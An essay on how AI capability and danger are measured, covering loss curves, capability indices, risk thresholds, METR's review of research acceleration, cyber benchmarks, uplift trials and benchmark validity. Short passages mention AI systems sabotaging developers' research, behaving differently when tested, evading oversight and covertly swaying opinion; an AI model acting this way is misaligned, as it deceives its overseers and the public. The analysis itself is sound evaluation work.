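In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The paper gives the losses of OpenAI's models on internal code kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% on the correct token.

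*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. Because loss has equal steps, we can meaningfully say that it fell seven times as fast, but not that ability grew seven times as fast.

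The result still depends on how OpenAI took the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its loss per token is 0.9 when the passage is split into 100 tokens but 1.0 when it is split into 90, though the model predicts the passage equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of the chart could be an artefact of measurement. The faster fall in loss could also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once.

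Converting loss into ability is harder still. Lewis compares loss with human reaction time, which is measured in seconds and related to intelligence, though nobody thinks that halving it makes someone twice as clever. Similarly, expanding a person's vocabulary from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves their command of a language far more than expanding it from 30,000 to 31,000.

Zero loss is also of limited use as a reference point, because no model could predict every token of real code with certainty. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss; if it were 0.3, about a quarter. Even if we knew the minimum, we could not tell from it which abilities appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted that.

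Loss can even put models in the wrong order. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their capability scores. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*).

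In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much improvement loss fails to capture among models that anyone can download. For reasoning models whose base models have the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise about 52% as fast as the best scores do (95% interval of 35% to 75%). Developers can still use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

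### What survives without equal steps

Some conclusions only require a measure to put models in the right order. A measure can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others and still show which of two models is better, as long as it never reverses their order. Fitting a different curve to the results often doesn't change the order. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) analyses models' results on a set of mathematical programming puzzles with both METR's logistic curve and a curve that falls exponentially with human time. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of similar size.

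Knowing only the order of models by ability also lets us compare the sizes of some steps. If GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 are in increasing order of ability, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be bigger than the step from GPT-4 to o1, because the first step includes the second. But we can't tell from the order alone whether the step from GPT-4 to o1 was bigger than the step from o1 to GPT-5.

Measuring gaps in calendar time partly avoids the problem. If one company's model matches a rival's score nine months later, the lag is nine months whether or not the scale's steps are equal. Months are therefore a good unit for the gap between two companies, but they don't show whether AI advanced further in the nine months before the rival's model or in the nine months after it.

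One can also compare several measures. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the faster trend since 2024, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index as a sanity check and finds that its growth rate roughly doubled at about the same time. This agreement is good evidence only if the measures have different errors, which Lewis doubts. OpenAI's loss record, which doesn't depend on benchmark design, shows a change in early 2026 but none in 2024. There could still have been an acceleration in 2024, because loss would have missed gains from reinforcement learning. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers AI companies' revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power as well as benchmarks. These other measures are less likely to share a benchmark's flaws, though things other than AI capability also affect each of them.

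People who accept the same scale can still disagree about the trend on it. METR published a chart of Anthropic's models and argued against a single jump in capability as the whole explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different lines and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data quite well.

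A third reply is to judge a measure by what it predicts, as Nguyen and Fithian did when they tested their curve on new tasks. This can show that one test is more useful than another, or that one conversion from minutes to success is more accurate, but it can't by itself show which scale has equal steps. A formula that makes predictions from a model's index score can be rewritten to make the same predictions from the square of that score. To prefer one version, we need a reason to think that its formula describes something real.

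### Thermometers and mental tests

Temperature scales once had the same problem. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people came to trust thermometers before they had any independent way to check them. They began with fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them into equal parts. But alcohol and mercury expand slightly differently, so two thermometers that agreed at both fixed points could differ by several degrees in between, and comparing them couldn't show which was wrong.

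Even the fixed points on a temperature scale were hard to establish, since water can get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. The temperature of the steam above it was steadier. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type, reasoning that those of a good type should at least give matching readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely.

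William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of an ideal heat engine to define a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. If the engine takes in 100 units of heat from a hot body and gives up 75 to a cold one, the cold body's temperature on this scale is 75% of the hot body's. This let physicists work out how far real gas thermometers departed from the scale and correct them.

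Psychology has not had a comparable success. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that his field assumes mental abilities are quantities because its statistical models require it, without first testing whether they are. One person might have more of an ability than another, but not by any definite amount. Lewis reports a puzzle that Michell raised about item response models. Suppose each question were so precise that everyone above a certain ability always got it right and everyone below always got it wrong. The results would then show the order of people's abilities but not the distances between them. It seems strange that a real quantity should lose its unit as the measurements improve. One possible answer is that the variation in people's success carries information about their ability, and perfectly precise questions remove that variation.

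AI measurement has some advantages over psychological measurement. Testers can reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, and prediction loss falls fairly regularly as developers increase computing power. But mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas AI progress looks roughly linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon. The index has two fixed points of a kind, the scores Epoch AI assigns to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Like the freezing and boiling points of water, they set the zero and the size of the unit, but they don't show that the steps in between are equal. For now, AI measurement is closer to psychology than to thermometry, mainly because there is no accepted theory of what it measures.

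Ord proposed one such theory for time horizons in 2025. He observed that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, which would give every AI agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Later analyses found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on, and Ord abandoned the constant rate.

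*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows why neither conclusion follows from success rates alone. Suppose an agent has a 90% risk of failure per hour on half of its tasks and a 10% risk on the other half. It fails in the first hour 50% of the time. Most of the remaining tasks are the safer ones, so its risk in the second hour is only 18%, even though the risk on each task never changed. To learn how the risk changes within a task, researchers need other evidence, such as repeated runs of the same task and records of where each run fails.

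## Do capability scores warn of danger, or must danger be measured directly?

A scale with uneven steps could still be used to identify dangerous models. If all models above a certain score, and none below it, could do serious harm, people would only need to know whether a new model scored above it. Critics of general scores doubt that any such score exists. Instead of measuring intelligence, they would test whether a system can help someone make a nerve agent, break into a hospital's computers or speed up AI research, and measure each ability in whatever unit suits it.

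Lewis similarly recommends that people argue about specifics wherever they can, because of the lack of equal steps. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, they can look at incidents, insurance premiums, recorded software flaws, test results and what security staff report. Lewis considers all of these murky, but at least some of them are concrete.

### From a threat to a threshold

Testers begin with a threat scenario, an account of who would do what to cause harm. Suppose a small criminal group might use an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers. The group would have to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits it, move from the first machine to more important ones, and avoid notice throughout. Testers then find or build a test for each of these abilities, such as a mock network for the AI system to break into. Finally, someone has to set the danger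 threshold, the level of test results that would call for extra safeguards or limits.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes how one developer assesses danger from its models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers its threat scenarios, the evidence about what its models can do and tend to do, its safeguards, and the remaining risk. The policy has four thresholds.

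| Threshold | What would count as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | The system significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | A well-funded team could use the system in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
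| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the system and give it wide access, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research | The system could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

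The weapons thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. For new weapons, Anthropic compares a team using the system with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Keeping this baseline fixed makes gradual gains visible. If each new model raised a team's chance of success by four percentage points over the previous model, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would add 40 points.

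A misaligned system is one with goals that its developers did not intend. The level of capability at which such a system becomes dangerous depends partly on how people use it, so the same model could be above that level in one company and below it in another. A test score alone therefore could not show whether the model is dangerous.

Most of the wording leaves a lot to judgment. Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly", and it concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The consequences of passing one have also changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will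 not commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

### Ten steps

All this is much more work than reading off an average score, but the average need not rise in step with the danger. To see why, suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others.

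| Success at each step | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the average score on the ten steps rises by 15 points, which would look unremarkable on a chart of AI progress, but the plan becomes more than five times as likely to work.

Two systems with the same average score can also pose very different dangers. A system that succeeds at each step of a ten-step plan 90% of the time completes the plan 35% of the time. Another that always succeeds at nine of the steps but can't do the tenth also averages 90% but never completes the plan. It could suddenly become able to complete the plan if someone gave it a tool for the missing step or did that step for it. A threat scenario therefore has to include the people and tools the system would have available.

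If a system has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, a single attempt usually fails, but ten independent attempts have about a 68% chance of at least one success. An attacker with many copies of the system can therefore tolerate a high failure rate, unless the early failures alert the defenders.

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview carry out a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The model completed 22 steps on average, or 69%, and finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts. If 69% had been its chance of success at each step, it would have finished all 32 in about six of every million attempts. The average is misleading because a failure at one step can keep a system from completing any later ones. If every attempt ended at the first failure, a success rate of about 96%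 per step would give three complete attacks in ten and an average of about 18 completed steps, not far from the 22 observed.

The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, with no security staff trying to stop the attack. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS expects real attacks of this kind to be opportunistic, exploiting years of poor security and backlogs of unfixed flaws. It adds that attackers with more computing power will get better results on complex tasks. A given level of skill is therefore more dangerous when defences are poor, when attackers can run many copies of the model, and when the model is open to anyone rather than only to a few vetted organisations.

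Danger also depends on what a system tends to do. A model that could sabotage its developer's research but reliably doesn't is less dangerous than an equally capable model that sometimes does. Models may behave differently during tests than in ordinary use, so good test behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems.

### A warning from a general index

None of this makes general scores useless as a warning. The main public evidence about Anthropic's automated-research threshold comes from one.

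METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing roughly twice as fast as before. The part of its analysis that it could publish relies largely on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They found that index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

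Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

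Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Outsiders also see fewer models, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at the Mythos models and no other change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

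Measuring whether the pace of progress has doubled also requires a scale with equal steps. Anthropic's example avoids this problem by using effective computing power. If computation and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective computing power grows 9-fold, and doubled progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. But METR's figure of 1.9 is based on index points, so it can be used to answer Anthropic's question only if the index rises by the same amount each time effective computing power multiplies by a given factor.

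Even a doubling would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes, as in Anthropic's example, that the amount of computation keeps tripling each year. To reach 81-fold growth, efficiency then has to improve 27-fold instead of 3-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, going three times as fast with no extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

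Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but this agreement is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

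### Crossing a threshold before anyone can see it

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR's uncertainty was too wide to tell whether the true value was just above or just below 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

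METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it would not have meant immediate disaster. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. Its policy allows this because it applies whether Anthropic observes a doubling or only expects one. The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

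A good reason to act on a forecast is that a faster trend in scores appears only after developers have trained the better models, when the research that caused it is already done. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But acting on a forecast leaves outsiders with even less to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions had kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

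The other route to the threshold is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. Zinner reports that Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 close to doing so. The pace of progress could still have doubled, because AI can speed up research without producing the best ideas. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time on ideas and the rest on writing code, running experiments and reading results. If AI did those other tasks almost instantly, researchers would work nearly five times as fast.

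### What general scores miss

A score that averages many subjects can hide a jump in one of them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in hacking ability, and sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

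On the general index, by contrast, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos, score too close together to rank. The comparison is loose because these are not exactly the models that Epoch AI compared on cybersecurity, but it suggests that someone watching only the general index could easily have missed the difference.

Specialised tests also nearly failed to show the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear only when testers used newer, harder benchmarks and the stronger version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to selected organisations.

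Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Finding flaws is a different ability, and the best models had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding them in source code, so it looked at what had happened in practice. At 21 notable organisations, serious recorded flaws were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software included up to $100 million of free use, so people may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

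People drew different lessons from this. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) contrasts worried policymakers with security professionals who saw a smaller threat, and notes that comparable capabilities had been available for some time. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was evenly split on the question in the title. But Wiblin argued that the right response depends on a model's absolute capabilities and on the trend, not on its lead over other models. If earlier models were already nearly as good at finding flaws, the danger began before people became alarmed, which is hardly reassuring. Wiblin also points out that a straight line on a chart does not rule out a huge jump in practical impact, as the ten-step plan illustrates.

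Some dangerous abilities have been missing from public benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities and tendencies listed under the European Union's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the Act, 61.6% were about the tendency to make things up and 31.2% were about reliability. None covered the abilities most important for a loss of human control, such as evading oversight, self-replication and developing AI autonomously.

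The zero applies only to public benchmarks, and developers and outside testers run many tests that they don't release. But an index built from public benchmarks can warn of these abilities only indirectly, through any correlation with the abilities that the benchmarks cover. That correlation could be strong if AI abilities mostly rise together, but outsiders can't check without public tests of these abilities.

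More tests would help only if they were sound. Caban reports that, in one evaluation of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had flawed tasks, and that agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. Caban adds that flaws at different stages compound. If a test loses 30% of its validity through poorly chosen tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through bad grading, it keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban offers this only as a rough bound, and validity probably can't be expressed as a percentage. Still, a direct test of danger can fail at each of these stages, just as any other benchmark can.

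### When ability and effect come apart

Even if testers are certain that a model has a dangerous ability, they may still misjudge how much effect it will have in the world. A hypothetical chatbot might shift opinion on a policy by 20 percentage points in one conversation when it argues openly, but by only 1 point over several weeks when it covertly slips its arguments into other conversations.

A tester who measured only the open conversation would greatly overestimate the covert campaign's effect on each person. But the covert campaign could still be more dangerous, because it might reach many more people. If one point means that one person in a hundred changes sides, a one-point effect from a covert campaign among 50 million users would change 500,000 minds. A 20-point effect from open conversations with the million people willing to have them would change 200,000.

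Counts of recorded software flaws, such as those from the 21 organisations, raise a similar problem. Suppose the number of recorded flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year, while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1%. Attackers would then be exploiting 1,000 flaws instead of 500, so the danger would grow even though the share had not changed.

The number of recorded flaws can double without software becoming twice as unsafe, because the flaws existed before anyone recorded them and developers can repair the ones they know about. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how quickly developers repair flaws, how much damage each attack causes, and how many flaws attackers find and keep secret.

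### Trials of uplift

A randomized trial is the most direct way to learn how much an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give a random half of the participants access to the system and compare the two groups' results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts these trials with benchmarks, which test the system without a user. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may, for instance, be keener or more skilled than those who don't, and might have done better anyway.

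METR ran trials of this kind with programmers. Lewis summarises the results as ranging from about 20% slower with AI to about 20% faster, with many caveats. Over the same period, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five. Someone who treated the time horizon as a measure of usefulness would have expected a far bigger gain.

Lewis also describes a discrepancy in the other direction. Several programmers said they no longer write code by hand, a large change in how they work, yet the time horizon stayed on its existing trend across the models and tools that caused the change. Perhaps programmers first used the help to make their work more pleasant and only later to work faster. Or perhaps earlier models were already good enough, and tools and habits took time to catch up. In either case, a measured ability can exist for months before its effect appears, which is a problem for anyone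 who hopes to judge danger by effects alone.

Trials have weaknesses too. If participants in the control group secretly use AI, the measured uplift shrinks. Suppose 15% of people can complete a task with AI and 5% can without it. If half the control group cheats, 10% of that group will succeed, and a true uplift of ten points will be measured as five points. Developers may also update the model during the trial, and a better one is usually available by the time researchers publish. A trial with volunteers in a short, artificial task may not predict what a determined group would do over several months. In trials about weapons, researchers must use a harmless substitute for the real task.

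The word "uplift" causes confusion because organisations use it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's institute uses it for help to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model to the next. Two reports of "no significant uplift" could therefore be about different things.

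### Money as a measure

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because their units matter to people in their own right. The price customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment would obviously matter, whereas it is unclear whether anyone should worry about a score of 300 on Epoch AI's index. Lewis adds that in most accounts of how AI transforms the world, it drastically changes the economy along the way.

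Revenue is the easiest of these to follow. Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The apparent acceleration may reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Todd points out that Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

If a company with 90 units of revenue triples its revenue each year and another with 10 units grows tenfold each year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Revenue can also differ from value. Todd expects prices to be lower than what the service is worth, because free models compete with paid ones.

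Company income and investment have grown roughly exponentially, but Lewis finds any effect on employment hard to see. People may buy more of a kind of work when it gets cheaper, so AI can speed up a task without eliminating jobs. Investors may also be paying for growth that never comes, and statisticians have trouble pricing products that keep changing.

Economic measures can also fail to warn of danger. A model's ability to help a group build a biological weapon might earn its developer nothing, so it would not show up in economic data before an attack. Economic measures respond late when a company uses its best models mainly for its own research, because that use brings in no sales. METR needed inside access to Anthropic to look for any acceleration in research there.

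## What a usable measure would have to do

Someone who has to decide whether to release, restrict or buy a model needs a measure that suits the decision. The existing measures all fall short in some way. Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index mean nothing outside the index, METR keeps running out of hard tasks for its time horizon, and revenue may not reveal a danger until after it has caused harm. A measure that met nine requirements would avoid the most important failures.

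| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Name the decision the measure serves | An accurate score that nobody can act on |
| Define the construct before writing tests | A test of whatever was easiest to collect or score |
| Declare the kind of scale | Calling a model "twice as good" on a scale that only ranks |
| Keep anchors that do not change with the models | A score that changes when the model has not |
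| Show that a task measures the same thing in people and models, or stop comparing them | Taking a model with a lawyer's exam score for a lawyer |
| Report a profile and its weakest links as well as any average | An average that hides one dangerous ability or one missing step |
| State how hard testers tried to elicit the ability | Mistaking a half-hearted test for a weak model |
| Leave room above present systems | Scores that level off while ability keeps rising |
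| Predict outcomes outside the test | Scores that rise while nothing changes in the world |

### From a decision to a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It tells testers to decide first why they are testing. The purpose affects how they should summarize the results, since average accuracy may suit someone choosing a model for office work, while someone assessing a risk may need the worst-case result.

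*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks testers to say whether their claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is an outcome people can observe, such as the share of tax returns a model fills in correctly. Nobody can directly observe a construct such as reasoning, so a claim about it needs a longer argument.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels, adapted from work by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term such as "mathematical reasoning". The systematized concept is one explicit definition of the term, including which observable behaviours count and how to combine them. The instrument consists of the questions, instructions and scoring rules, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

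Their main example is measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The definition lists kinds of phrase, such as comparisons to animals, and the score is the number of times they occur. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", which would be a fault in the definition. An audit might find a bug that drops one kind of phrase from the total, which would be a fault in the instrument. Fixing one would not fix the other. Writing the definition down separately also lets people argue about it without being able to read the code.

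Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining the concept. The MATH benchmark was meant to measure problem-solving, while FrontierMath came from an interest in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, it is hard to tell whether a test is faulty or the developers meant different things by mathematical ability.

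### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Bean and colleagues looked for such gaps in their review of benchmark validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept 445 after screening by keyword search, a language model and expert reviewers. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were readily available. About 61% defined their target as a combination of several abilities, which a single score can't separate.

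These percentages are rough. When pairs of reviewers independently classified 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. One is to separately test skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, testers should check how well each model follows that format when the question is easy. The International Network's guidance repeats several checklist items almost word for word.

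In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models alike. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched one another. Rankings also tended to match more closely between benchmarks that shared an answer format and scoring method than between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

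Models' scores on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. A developer could therefore report progress on bias after improving only the model's reasoning.

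### Nomological networks

A nomological network is a web of predicted relations between a construct and other measurements. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the idea in 1955. Freiesleben argues that it suits language models better than two later accounts of validity. On Denny Borsboom's account, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists inside the test-taker and causes the scores. That is hard to show for a language model, because the internal mechanisms researchers have found are mostly for narrow behaviours such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports a particular use of a score, but this helps little in deciding what "reasoning" means.

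Researchers who follow Freiesleben's advice to set out the relations between abilities first might predict that reasoning correlates with working memory but hardly at all with emotional intelligence. They then build tests for narrow tasks, combine the results into a reasoning score, and compare the correlations across many models with the predictions. If the correlations don't match the predictions, they have to revise either the tests or the predicted relations.

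Researchers can't tell from the data alone whether to revise the theory or the benchmark. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for a first failure, but researchers who always blamed the benchmark could protect any theory from the evidence.

The common factor in AI scores can also make two abilities correlate when they have nothing else in common. If reasoning and emotional intelligence scores each correlated at 0.85 with general capability, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.72 between them (0.85 × 0.85), and the prediction of almost none would fail. A network for AI should therefore predict the correlations that remain after researchers control for general capability. Desai and colleagues suggest this adjustment for future work but did not make it, so the common factor may explain much of the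 overlap they found between reasoning and knowledge.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of the construct being measured have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. Suppose two pupils are equally good at arithmetic, but only one knows the rules of cricket. A word problem about a cricket match will favour that pupil, so it does not measure arithmetic in the same way for both.

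Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply this to people and language models. In their notation, slightly simplified, the score on one test item is:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the test-taker's true level of the construct, α is the item's starting point, λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ξ, and ε is noise. Suppose α is 50 and λ is 10 for people, but α is 70 and λ is 2 for models. Ignoring noise, a person and a model that both score 80 have true levels of 3 and 5. If λ were 10 for both groups but α still differed, a ten-point gap would mean the same among models as among people, but a model and a person with the same score would still have different true levels. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore warns against comparing the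 average scores of people and models until researchers have shown that the starting points match too.

Personality tests fail this check badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one such test run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like an ordinary person even though its answers showed no personality.

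Ability tests can have the same weakness. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of the 1,031 questions in a Brazilian national exam.

Checking invariance is awkward because the usual method compares people and models of equal ability, and finding such pairs requires a measure that already works for both. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces a similar problem when comparing versions of a benchmark in different languages, and checks whether the questions keep the same order of difficulty in each. Testers could run the same check on people and models. If the questions that are hardest for people are easy for models, a shared total score is suspect. A matching order would be encouraging but would not prove that the starting points match.

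Testers can often judge what a model produces without comparing its abilities to a person's. They can check whether a computer program runs, whoever wrote it. They can also report that a model produces in an hour what costs an employer a week of wages, without having to show that the model has a programmer's abilities.

### Two frameworks from 2026

Google DeepMind's framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) meets some of the nine requirements well. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. AI systems and a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

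The framework defines its constructs first, reports a profile, calls for error estimates, and uses a human sample that does not change when new models appear. But it isn't tied to a particular decision, and its percentages show only how a system ranks against the human sample. A system that beats everyone in the sample and a far stronger successor would both score 100%. Giving people and systems the same tools makes the comparison fairer but doesn't establish invariance, meaning that the tests measure the same thing in both. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how the faculties relate to real-world performance.

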